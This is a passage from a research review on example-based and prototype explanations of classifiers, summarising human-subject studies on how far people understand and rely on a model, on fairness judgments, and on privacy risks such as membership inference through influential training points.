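| Share of answers predicted | Control group | Examples and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| When the network was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the network was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

People in the control group mostly expected the network to agree with them. The explanations made people more willing to predict a mistake, including when the network was right. This raised the overall score because the network was wrong on so many of the photographs in the experiment. If people behaved the same way with a network that was right 80% of the time, the explanations would lower the overall score from about 75% to 72%. They would help only if the network was wrong on more than about 36% of the photographs.

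Other groups in the experiment saw only examples or only heatmaps. Heatmaps helped people spot mistakes in familiar categories, such as a photograph of a barn that the network classified as a flagpole. Whole examples helped people predict the network's correct answers in unfamiliar categories, which might include two similar breeds of terrier. The examples may therefore have worked much as they did in the fox pilot, by teaching people what the categories look like.

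### Judging a mistake

Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which people draw an object and a neural network tries to name it. When the network failed, some users saw typical training drawings of the object they had meant to draw, and others saw drawings of other objects that resembled their own drawing. Microsoft's *Image recognition* illustrates a design guideline with a display of the first kind, which shows training drawings of avocados.

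Users who saw typical drawings felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Near misses did not always improve users' opinions, possibly because they exposed the network's limitations. Users reported only their impressions and did not have to predict which drawings the network would recognise. Near misses may well be more informative than typical drawings, since they show what the network could have confused the drawing with. A lower opinion of a network that has just failed may also be more accurate.

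Examples can improve people's opinion of a wrong answer too. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments, with 349 participants in all, on a classifier of handwritten digits and its case-based twin. Some participants saw similar training digits with each classification, and others did not. The examples made misclassifications seem more correct, but they had no such effect on correct classifications and did not change overall trust in the system. Trust fell once more than 4% of classifications were wrong.

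*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies of the same kind, apparently including those two, with error rates from 3% to 60%. Again, the explanations affected only how people perceived errors.

This effect may arise because similar training digits make a mistake understandable, as with the 6 that Kenny and Keane's network misread as a 0, so people who rate the mistake as less wrong have not necessarily been fooled. The participants in Kenny and colleagues' studies still recognised the errors as errors. But anyone can check a digit, and the same shift in opinion could do more harm when most people cannot check the answer, such as whether a bird is a Brewer's sparrow.

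### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on 950 people in 19 studies, most of which used photographs of birds. They usually hid the names of the classes so that participants had to rely on the explanations. They compared two part-prototype models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class, so random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The last column of the table covers only photographs that the model had classified correctly.

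| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

People believed most of the wrong predictions with every method. With ProtoTree, they believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. The gap between how often they believed right and wrong predictions was largest with ProtoPNet, at about 20 percentage points, so its prototypes carried some information about whether a prediction was right.

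Kim and colleagues attribute participants' belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. But the experiment cannot show that the explanations raised this belief, because it had no group without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the class names were hidden. Participants may have assumed that a classifier is usually right. The digit experiments provide stronger evidence on this point because they compared people with and without examples.

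In the second task, Grad-CAM's heatmaps were more useful than either kind of prototype when the model was right. When the model was wrong, people using Grad-CAM picked the correct class only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. Kim and colleagues do not report this figure for the part-prototype models.

ProtoTree's poor result may be due to participants judging which patches matched differently from the model. Confusion about decision trees was probably not the cause, since participants scored 86.5% on questions about a simple one. Their similarity ratings, however, had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores. For ProtoPNet, the relationship was not statistically significant, but the published p-values are consistent with a comparison of only ten points, too few to rule out moderate agreement.

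### Following the arithmetic without trusting the pictures

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticise several features of HIVE. It asked participants for fine-grained ratings, which can be unreliable when people interpret the scale differently. It marked prototypes with rectangles, which can include parts of the image that the model did not respond to. It also grouped the prototypes by class and hid their scores, although many of these models combine scores from all classes to reach a decision.

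Their own experiments used images of birds, cars, and a mixture of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves, with participants from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Besides ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool, they tested three other descendants of ProtoPNet: TesNet, which pushes the prototypes of a class to differ from one another; Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes can change shape; and SPARROW, which is designed to produce narrower and more distinct prototypes. They asked whether the prototype marks a relevant part of the object, whether the matching region in the new image shows the same thing, and whether a person can work out the model's prediction from its ten most active prototypes.

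| Model | Prototype acceptable | Match looks similar | Prediction guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95% | 43% | 93% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% | 96% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% | 49% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60% | 35% | 90% |
| SPARROW | 52% | 37% | 85% |

The middle column is the strongest evidence against the idea that "this looks like that". Participants compared two matches at a time and could choose one, both or neither. Choosing exactly one every time would have given an average of 50%, so the lower averages mean that people answered "neither" more often than "both".

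People could guess 96% of ProtoPNet's predictions, even though most of the matches did not look similar to them, because each prototype came with its class number and a confidence score. If seven of the ten prototypes belonged to class 12 and had high scores, a participant could answer "12" without looking at the pictures. The 96% therefore shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's final calculation. HIVE's 54.5% comes closer to measuring what people can tell from the pictures.

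Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which the top ten prototypes alone led to the same prediction as the full model. That was true of 12% of ProtoPool's predictions on birds, and its score of 49% comes from those predictions. Keeping 100 of its 202 prototypes raised the figure from 12% to 39%, so most of its predictions depend on more prototypes than people would want to inspect. Participants also saw the top three classes for each of ProtoPool's shared prototypes, which made counting less useful.

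TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven classes of animals with only one prototype per class, though those prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. The model classifies an image correctly if the image is closer to the right prototype than to the other six, even if it hardly resembles that prototype. This helps explain the dissimilar matches, since training for accuracy does not by itself produce matches that a person would accept.

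Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also found that people could often name a prototype's class without rating the prototype as fully useful. They showed 15 people prototypes from ten classes of everyday objects and asked which class each came from. The answers were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, but participants rated only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's as fully useful for identifying the class. The naming task mainly tests whether the patches are recognisable, and a patch that shows a whole snowmobile is easy to name.

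In a 2026 study of ProDG, Borycki and colleagues asked people to choose between two explanations of an image, one from the classes that the model had activated most strongly and the other from random classes. On ImageNet, people picked the first 73% of the time with ProDG, compared with 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, another method based on prototypes. Guessing would have given 50%. People did less well on birds, where the classes look more alike.

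This is weak evidence that ProDG explains a model better than its rivals. The paper does not give the number of participants, and the study used only three ImageNet images. The published standard deviations and p-values would require about 60 answers for ProDG but more than 500 for EPIC, so the figures probably come from separate studies. The instructions also told people to choose the explanation that better matched the image. People could do that by noticing a tortoise in both the image and the explanation, without learning anything about the model. Because ProDG generates its pictures, the result is also limited evidence about real training examples.

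### What people prefer and what they consider fair

People often like examples more than their performance with them justifies. HIVE's participants rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 after learning their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better. They still wanted a model to be more accurate before they would give up explanations, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. These averages include people who saw heatmaps.

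In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked people to compare several styles of explanation. Participants preferred training examples for images, audio and sensor data, but highlighted words for the sentiment of a text. Such a preference can be a good reason to offer examples, but it doesn't measure how well people understand the classifier.

In a second study, Yang and colleagues let people choose between sets of examples. People preferred the sets that had helped the simulated learner to random or misleading ones, so preference matched usefulness in this case.

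Examples are less popular when the classifier makes decisions about people. In *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) presented people with automated decisions on loans, insurance and similar matters, using different styles of explanation. The case-based style described a similar past customer. People who saw several styles judged the case-based one less just than the others. When each person saw only one style, differences between the scenarios hid any effect of the explanation.

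*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) studied predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, and its participants also considered case-based explanations less fair. This is probably because such explanations make it obvious that the outcome depends on what other people did. That isn't a concern when classifying birds, but a loan applicant may reasonably object to being refused because a stranger failed to repay a loan.

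A lower fairness rating can therefore reflect a fault in the model rather than in the explanation. If a model really classifies people by superficially similar cases, an explanation that shows this is working as intended. Dodge and colleagues also found that different styles of explanation expose different fairness problems, so an organisation that chose the highest-rated style could end up hiding some of them.

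### The argument from cognitive fit

In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that prototypes suit the way people think. They focus on tabular data, such as medical or financial records, where an explanation is usually a list of features with an importance score for each. They draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and analytical. Interpreting dozens of importance scores requires System 2. Many users find that too much effort, so they fall back on intuition and accept the model's answer. With a prototype, they can use System 1 from the start, as a doctor does when recognising a typical case of a disease.

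Karolczak and Stefanowski also argue that prototypes prompt scrutiny when something is wrong, because a user who sees a prototype that clashes with their own idea of the class should stop and think. They therefore call prototypes natural "cognitive forcing functions", a term for measures that interrupt quick judgement and make people analyse a decision. If the argument is right, users could check most predictions at a glance and examine only the suspicious ones closely.

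Evidence is mixed on whether prototypes are quick to use. In the fox pilot, people were fastest with prototypes alone but still took about a minute per question. HIVE's studies took an average of 13.6 minutes with ProtoPNet and 10.4 with ProtoTree, compared with about 7 for each kind of heatmap. Matching many small patches seems to take more effort than looking at a few whole pictures.

The claim about scrutiny is harder to defend, because a mismatch is a useful warning only if it occurs mostly when the model is wrong. In Davoodi and colleagues' experiments, about 60% of ProtoPNet's matches looked dissimilar to people, yet the model was at least 70% accurate. Even if every match behind a wrong prediction looked dissimilar, roughly 40% of the matches behind right predictions must have too. With so many false alarms, users might learn to ignore the warnings.

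Similar cases may not provide this warning, because when the network misreads a 6 as a 0, the search returns the 0s that look most like a 6. That may be why the examples in the digit experiments made errors seem more reasonable. A prototype chosen without reference to the case, such as an ordinary round 0, would be more likely to produce the clash that Karolczak and Stefanowski have in mind. As far as I can tell from the published results, none of these experiments compared similar cases with such prototypes.

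Yang and colleagues' experiment is the best support for the scrutiny claim. People who saw explanations predicted more of the network's mistakes, and they also became more suspicious of its correct answers. But heatmaps accounted for the improvement in familiar categories, where users are most likely to have a clear mental prototype to compare with the one on the screen.

Karolczak and Stefanowski cite a "human-centric study" as evidence that prototypical parts improve interpretability. The study appears to be by Davoodi and colleagues, who compared prototype methods with one another and had no group without prototypes. Karolczak and Stefanowski also cite a study, apparently by Jeyakumar and colleagues, as showing that examples improve comprehension and that people prefer them, but its participants only compared explanations.

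Apart from those on preference and fairness, all of these experiments used images or drawings, so they test a proposal about tables only indirectly. Explaining by example may be harder with tables, because people can take in a photograph of a robin at once but have to read a patient record with 500 columns one entry at a time. Karolczak and Stefanowski accept that whole records would overload users, and recommend prototypes made of a few related features, such as low income combined with high debt. They also say that nobody has yet built a generally usable classifier of this kind for tables, and that the claimed cognitive benefits remain "largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings".

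## Whether examples improve decisions made with a classifier's advice

A birdwatcher who photographs an unfamiliar bird has to decide whether to accept the species a classifier suggests, and seldom needs to predict the classifier's answers. Useful examples would lead people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but in most experiments examples have improved one of these and worsened the other.

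### Measuring reliance

Researchers usually compare the accuracy of people alone, the model alone, and people who see the model's advice. If people with advice do better than both, they call it complementary performance. This is possible only if people and the model make different mistakes and people can often tell which of the two is wrong.

Accuracy with advice depends on how often the advice is right:

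$$\text{accuracy with advice} = p\,a + (1-p)\,r.$$

Here $p$ is the share of advice that is right, $a$ is people's accuracy when it is right, and $r$ is their accuracy when it is wrong. If the task is to accept or reject an answer, $a$ is the share of right advice that people accept and $r$ is the share of wrong advice that they reject. Someone who accepts everything scores $p$, the same as the model. To beat that, a person has to reject more wrong answers than right ones. If a model gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, a person who rejects nine of the wrong answers and nine of the right ones still scores 90%.

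Most experiments include far more wrong advice than the model would normally give, because otherwise there would be too few errors to study. A level of suspicion that raises the overall score in the experiment can therefore lead to worse decisions in ordinary use. Putting the measured $a$ and $r$ into the formula with the model's ordinary accuracy is one way to check for this, assuming people would behave the same way.

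These rates do not show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, therefore had people answer both before and after seeing the advice. They used two fractions that Schemmer and colleagues had proposed:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to match right advice}}{\text{wrong first answers that met right advice}},$$

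$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{right first answers that met wrong advice}}.$$

Suppose a model is right on seven of 12 photographs. A person initially gets three of those seven wrong and switches to the right answer on two of the three, so relative AI reliance is 2/3. On the five photographs that the model gets wrong, the person initially gets three right and keeps two of those answers, so relative self-reliance is also 2/3. The person's score rises from seven to eight, one more than the model's.

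Many studies measure either overreliance, the acceptance of wrong advice, or underreliance, the rejection of right advice, but not both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, lists 13 studies that measured overreliance but only eight that measured underreliance. A display that made people distrust all advice would look like a success in a study that measured only overreliance.

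### Similar cases compared with feature highlights

The most favourable result for examples comes from Chen, Liao and colleagues' *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). They gave 26 people 16 cases to judge, first unaided and then with advice from a random forest. Half the participants judged from a census profile whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. For eight cases, participants saw highlights showing how much each feature or word had contributed to the prediction. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar training cases, each with its true label and the model's prediction for it. The model was right on ten of the 16 cases.

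| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with advice and highlights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with advice and examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

With examples, people were more accurate than they were alone and more accurate than the model. Highlights did not clearly achieve this in either task. But Chen and colleagues had deliberately included extra model errors. On ordinary test data, the income model was right 80.8% of the time and the profession model 75.4%. With examples, participants in the income task were right in 91% of cases where the model was right and 38% of cases where it was wrong. At the model's ordinary accuracy, those rates would make people right 80.7% of the time, practically the same as the model alone. The same calculation for professions gives 75.8%, against 75.4% for the model. Highlights would give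 about 73% in both tasks, so examples would still be better than highlights but would have practically no advantage over the model.

Much of the examples' effect seems to have come from their labels. Participants made 78 decisions in which they saw examples and the model's advice was wrong. In 23 of these, the model had also misclassified both of the similar cases, and participants gave the right answer 20 times. In the other 55, they did so only 14 times. The model never misclassified both similar cases when its advice was right, so errors on both were a reliable sign of wrong advice. A program could check for these errors and give the same warning without showing any examples.

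Some participants learned from the content of the examples. One correctly rejected "teacher" after noticing that the biography mentioned the same sort of art venue as the two similar biographies, both of which belonged to professors. Participants' preferences did not reliably match what helped them. Eleven preferred highlights and ten preferred examples, but seven of the eleven who preferred highlights had been more accurate with examples.

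The experiment was small, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. Most participants knew a good deal about machine learning, and they had to think aloud, which probably made them study the examples more closely than ordinary users would.

Casolin and colleagues ran a larger test without labels on the examples. They asked 274 people to identify the birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. The classifier's advice was right on seven of the photographs. One group saw only the advice. The others also saw highlighted pixels, the two most similar training photographs, or those two photographs with highlights.

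| Shown with the advice | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlights | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Examples with highlights | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

People who saw examples were significantly more likely to switch to correct advice than people who saw only highlights. They were also significantly more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one than people who saw no explanation. These effects roughly cancelled out, and no kind of explanation made people's final answers more accurate than the advice alone did.

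All four groups, with or without explanations, finished above both their own starting accuracy and the model's 58%. Casolin and colleagues show that these averages are misleading as evidence of complementary performance. Participants who started below the model's accuracy improved but did not significantly exceed it. Those who started at or above it finished well above it, but among them only the group without explanations improved, and the evidence for that improvement was weak.

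In a separate task, examples helped people work out which wrong species the model had named, but this did not help them reject wrong advice. Casolin and colleagues warn that good examples can mislead people. For nearly all the photographs in the main task, both examples belonged to the species the model had named.

### Nearest neighbours and matched parts

Giang Nguyen and Anh Nguyen worked with different colleagues on three experiments in which people accepted or rejected a network's label for a photograph. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested 320 people on either everyday ImageNet categories or dog breeds. Everyone saw the network's confidence, a definition of the predicted class and three random training photographs from that class. Some also saw a heatmap, and others also saw the three training photographs from the predicted class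 closest to the one being labelled.

On ImageNet, people with neighbours were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people with confidence scores alone. On dog breeds, neighbours lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%. A third of the photographs in each test were adversarial, with small changes designed to fool the network. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on natural photographs alone, weighting each kind of photograph by how often it occurs in the original dataset. On dogs, people with neighbours were then right 82.9% of the time, slightly more than the 81.1% from an automatic rule that accepted every label above a set confidence, while people without neighbours did worse than the rule. On ImageNet, people with neighbours still had an advantage of about four points over those with confidence scores alone. This is the best evidence that unlabelled similar cases can help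 when the classifier makes errors at a realistic rate.

An experiment by Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), reported in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, seems to contradict it. They tested 709 people on ImageNet and bird images, with half of the labels wrong. One classifier chose its label by a vote among the 20 nearest training images. Two others, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, first reordered the 50 nearest images by how well five patches in each matched patches in the new photograph. These two found the matches in different ways, and their explanations marked the matching patches with boxes.

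| Explanation | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 65.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.8% | 64.8% |
| Matched parts, EMD-Corr | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| Matched parts, CHM-Corr | 77.2% | 69.7% |

In the 2022 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people with no explanation did best on ImageNet. But each group had advice from a different classifier and saw different photographs, so the explanations may not have caused the differences. The 2021 experiment used one classifier throughout, which makes its comparison more reliable. The 2022 experiment also included a fairer test, in which people saw the pictures without the boxes marking which parts to compare. Removing the boxes lowered accuracy with CHM-Corr on birds from 69.7% to 65.7% but made no significant difference on ImageNet. Marking the parts seems to help when people don't know where to look.

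Showing matched parts helped mainly by making people more suspicious. On bird photographs, people rejected 53.5% of the wrong labels with CHM-Corr, 41.2% with no explanation and 33.2% with plain neighbours. They accepted 86.0% of the right labels with CHM-Corr and 89.9% with no explanation. By the formula above, CHM-Corr's explanations would be better than none only if the classifier were right less than about 76% of the time, and CHM-Corr was right on 83% of the bird photographs.

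Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the accuracy of accepting the most confident labels automatically and leaving people to judge the rest. On birds, this changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for every classifier, and accuracy was highest, at 87.5%, when people saw no explanation.

### How real examples support a wrong answer

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a young robin "wood thrush". The program then displays the training photographs of wood thrushes that look most like the bird. Every picture is correctly labelled and shows a spotted breast like the robin's. But the program would have displayed the closest matches it could find whether or not the bird was a thrush. The resemblance is good evidence for the label only if a bird of another species would usually produce a worse match. The viewer also can't see that a photograph of another young robin would have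 matched better.

This explains why neighbours help more with some classes than with others. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues' 2021 experiment, the network mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet. The nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, which exposed the mistake. With dogs, the neighbours often belonged to a breed almost identical to the right one, so someone who did not know the difference had no reason to reject the network's answer.

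When a classifier mislabels a young robin as a wood thrush, better retrieval can make the mistake more convincing, because a larger training set is more likely to contain a wood thrush that looks like the robin for the search to find. Expertise does not always protect against this. Casolin and colleagues describe a bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which experts were more susceptible than other participants to wrong advice that came with good examples of the wrong species.

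### Showing examples from rival classes

One remedy is to show what else the bird might be. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared two displays of five training photographs. The first showed the five nearest photographs from the predicted species, and the second showed the nearest photograph from each of the five species the classifier ranked most probable. For the young robin, the second display might put a thrush next to another young robin, so the viewer could see which matched better.

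Sixty people without special knowledge of birds took part in the test, 33 with the first display and 27 with the second. Half of the classifier's labels were wrong.

| Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted species only | 91.0% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| Five likely species | 79.8% | 49.3% | 64.6% |

People caught more than twice as many errors when shown rival species. Part of this was general caution, since they also rejected twice as many right labels. But they also got better at telling right labels from wrong ones. $d'$, a standard measure that separates this ability from caution, rises from about 0.58 to 0.82 when calculated from the group averages (0 would mean no ability).

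The benefit depends heavily on how often the classifier is wrong. The classifier was right on 88.6% of ordinary test photographs, so accepting every label would give that accuracy. If people behaved the same way at that rate, they would be right 83.1% of the time with examples of the predicted species only and 76.3% with examples of the five likely species. Examples of rival species would raise people's accuracy only if the classifier was right less than about 71% of the time.

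Accuracy counts accepting a wrong label and rejecting a right one as equally bad, which may not suit the purpose. If rejecting a label only means asking an expert, a few needless rejections may be acceptable to catch an error. But at the classifier's ordinary accuracy, about three quarters of the labels that people rejected would have been right, so the expert would spend most of the time confirming correct labels.

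The pictures contained more evidence than people managed to use. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network to compare a new photograph with the nearest one from each of ten likely species. Combining its scores with the classifier's probabilities raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%. Choosing among those species by embedding similarity alone gave only 60.2%. Even a network therefore needed training to tell similar species apart, and the volunteers had none beyond the study itself.

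Showing an example from a rival class is not enough to improve decisions if the examples are poorly chosen. Chen and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, which always showed one example from the predicted class and one from a different class. The examples did not improve decisions more than highlights did. Chen and colleagues point out that Wang and Yin used only examples that the model had classified correctly, so participants never saw its errors on similar cases. They also suspect that the examples were not always very similar to the case being decided.

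Clinicians may diagnose more accurately when they see evidence both for and against a diagnosis. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, published in May 2026, describes a study that presented evidence this way. Diagnostic accuracy improved compared with the usual display of a single prediction, but the study had only ten participants, too few to be conclusive.

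### Clinicians and prototype explanations

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on clinicians. *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey published in November 2026, calls it the only study in which clinicians used prototype explanations of medical images. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head. They worked through 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart, first unaided, then with a model's estimates, and finally with its explanations as well.

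The model was a version of ProtoPNet that placed each fetus in an age range about two weeks wide. To explain an estimate, it showed which parts of the image resembled parts of training images from known stages of pregnancy. Nicolson and colleagues reduced the number of active prototypes so that the four shown accounted, on average, for 80% of the model's reasoning.

| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
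| With the model's estimates | 15.7 days |
| With estimates and explanations | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The model's estimates clearly helped. Adding explanations brought a further gain of 1.4 days, but this was not statistically significant, and some of it could have come from practice, since every clinician did the stages in the same order. On average, clinicians would have done better if they had used the model's estimates unchanged.

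The effect varied widely among clinicians. With explanations, two clinicians' errors fell by 7.1 days, while four clinicians did worse, one by 4.6 days. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve, so the clinicians had some idea of whether the explanations were helping them.

The clinicians' comments suggest why the explanations failed for some of them. One wrote that the boxes and heatmaps "often bore no relationship to the test image". Another, whose error rose by 4.4 days, lost interest in the model and stopped looking at its estimates. Sonographers normally determine gestational age by measuring structures such as the circumference of the head, so they would not usually cite a resemblance between two patches of skull as a reason.

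Nicolson and colleagues needed a different measure of reliance because an estimate of age is rarely exactly right. They count reliance as appropriate if a clinician moves towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, and does not when it isn't. By this measure, reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of decisions without explanations and 69.2% with them, but the difference was not significant. The clinicians' confidence rose slightly, but their trust in the model did not. By the end of the study, they were less comfortable with the idea of using such algorithms in their own practice than at the start.

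In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024), 121 telehealth providers diagnosed strep throat from smartphone photographs and symptoms. One group saw two earlier cases with the diagnosis the AI system predicted and two with the opposite diagnosis. Two other groups saw feature contributions or figures on the system's accuracy. Overall, providers were more accurate with the AI system than with the Centor score, a standard checklist of symptoms, but they trusted its advice less and asked for more in-person tests. The system was a mock-up that was right in every case, so anyone who copied it would have had a perfect score, and the experiment could not test whether the examples would help providers reject wrong advice.

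The 2026 review reports more favorable results. Example-based methods, covered in 11 studies, had the most consistently positive results of the methods reviewed. But the review defines these methods broadly. The study it rates as strongest, with 118 participants, used artificial images that showed how a case would have to differ to get another diagnosis, and the reported benefits included trust and satisfaction. In a smaller but more relevant study, showing similar cases to 16 readers improved their accuracy, especially that of specialists. Casolin and colleagues also cite a clinical study by Du and colleagues that found no significant difference between examples and feature contributions in how often people accepted recommendations.

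### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the conflict comes from what each experiment compared. Chen and colleagues' participants did better with examples than with highlights, but no group saw the model's advice without an explanation, so participants might have done just as well with the advice alone. Casolin and colleagues included an advice-only group, and it had the highest final accuracy. The two studies also differ on when examples beat highlights. When the model was right, Chen and colleagues' participants answered correctly in 114 of 130 decisions with either display. When it was wrong, they answered correctly in 34 of 78 decisions with examples and 16 of 78 with highlights. In Casolin and colleagues' study, examples were better than highlights at getting people to follow correct advice, but not at helping them resist wrong advice. One likely reason for the difference is that only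 Chen and colleagues labeled the examples.

Studies also differ in what they count as good examples. For Casolin and colleagues, every example in a good set belongs to the predicted species. This makes the prediction easy to understand, but also more persuasive when it is wrong. In Chen and colleagues' study, the examples were useful because some showed the model making a mistake. A developer who removed misclassified cases to make the display look more sensible would also remove the best warning that the model may be wrong.

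The effect of examples also depends on what people already know, but not in a simple way. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments on decisions with AI advice, lists a task's risk, its subjectivity and the expertise it requires among the differences that make results hard to generalise. People can reject a lorikeet that looks wrong because they can see the relevant difference, but most cannot do this with two breeds of dog. In Chen and colleagues' study, the five participants who were least accurate unaided improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples, but they would have scored 62.5% by following the model every time. In Casolin and colleagues' study, the effects of examples on reliance appeared only among the more able participants, who had more correct answers that they could change to wrong ones.

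In a small addition to the 2021 experiment, six machine learning researchers who saw neighbours judged 76.7% of ImageNet labels correctly, and five who saw heatmaps judged 68.0% correctly. Those who saw neighbours scored almost the same as ordinary participants, so knowing how the explanation worked does not seem to have helped much.

The studies differed most in how often the advice was right, from a third of the time in the 2021 experiment to always in the strep throat study. When half of the advice is wrong, as in the experiment with rival species, a display that makes people doubt the advice will raise their scores. When the classifier is right nine times in ten, the same display will usually lower their scores, unless people are much better at spotting its errors than they have been so far.

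## Privacy and manipulation when training data is shown

A training photograph of a robin can be shown to users without harming anyone, but in medicine or lending, a similar past case is another person's record. Karolczak and Stefanowski warn that using such records as prototypes carries severe risks under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Explanations that highlight features can also leak information about the training data, but only indirectly.

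How much an explanation exposes people's records depends on the kind of example it shows. Prototypes show the same few people's records to every user. With a nearest-neighbour search, anyone who already has a person's record can check whether it was in the training data by submitting it and seeing whether it comes back at a distance of zero. Influential points are harder to predict, but they expose some people far more than others.

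### How much influential points reveal

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, trained logistic regressions on 2,000 census records, on 2,000 records of diabetic hospital patients, and on embeddings of 1,800 photographs from Koh and Liang's dog and fish dataset. They requested an explanation for every training record and checked whether the record itself was among the most influential points. If it was, the user knows for certain that the record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for instance if everyone in the dataset has diabetes.

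| Training records | Share of dataset | In the top five for their own prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital: all patients | 100% | 63% |
| Hospital: children under ten | 0.2% | 100% |
| Census: everyone | 100% | 21% |
| Census: Asian or Pacific Islander | 3% | 40% |
| Census: Black | 10% | 16% |
| Census: aged 10 to 20 | 5% | 1% |
| Animals: all photographs | 100% | 24% |
| Animals: birds | 0.6% | 84% |

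Unusual records tend to be influential because few other records constrain the same weights, as with the four children in Koh and Liang's hospital experiment. But being rare is not enough to expose someone. Almost nobody under 20 in the census data earned more than $50,000, so the model fits young people easily and no single record has much influence. Shokri and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the low figure for Black people. They call these findings preliminary, and the figure for young children comes from only about four records in each training set.

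An attacker who starts with no records has a harder task, because explanations keep returning the same outliers. One animal photograph was typically among the top five examples returned for 1,069 of the 1,800 training photographs, while about three quarters of the photographs never appeared. A search that avoided points it had already found recovered 99.4% of the animal photographs, but only 4.6% of the census records and 4.0% of the hospital records. This search is limited by the number of features. The photograph embeddings had 2,048 features, more than the number of photographs, while the census and hospital records had 104 and 127.

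Classifiers that use embeddings may therefore be especially exposed. However, the search took about 2,048 queries per photograph, or 3.7 million in all, and it submitted made-up embeddings instead of photographs. A real service could refuse that many queries and reject made-up embeddings. The census and hospital records were real, but the models were small and linear. With more training data, the share of records that revealed themselves fell slowly, while their number rose.

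Publishing scores without the examples still carries a privacy risk. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) shows that a record's Shapley value for a nearest-neighbour classifier can depend on whether a particular similar record is in the training set, so someone who sees the value can sometimes work out whether that other record was included. The attack is a proof of concept.

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use various kinds of explanation. It concludes that no kind of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. For example, limiting queries does not help when an explanation that a user received legitimately is passed on or stolen.

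### Disguising or replacing the records

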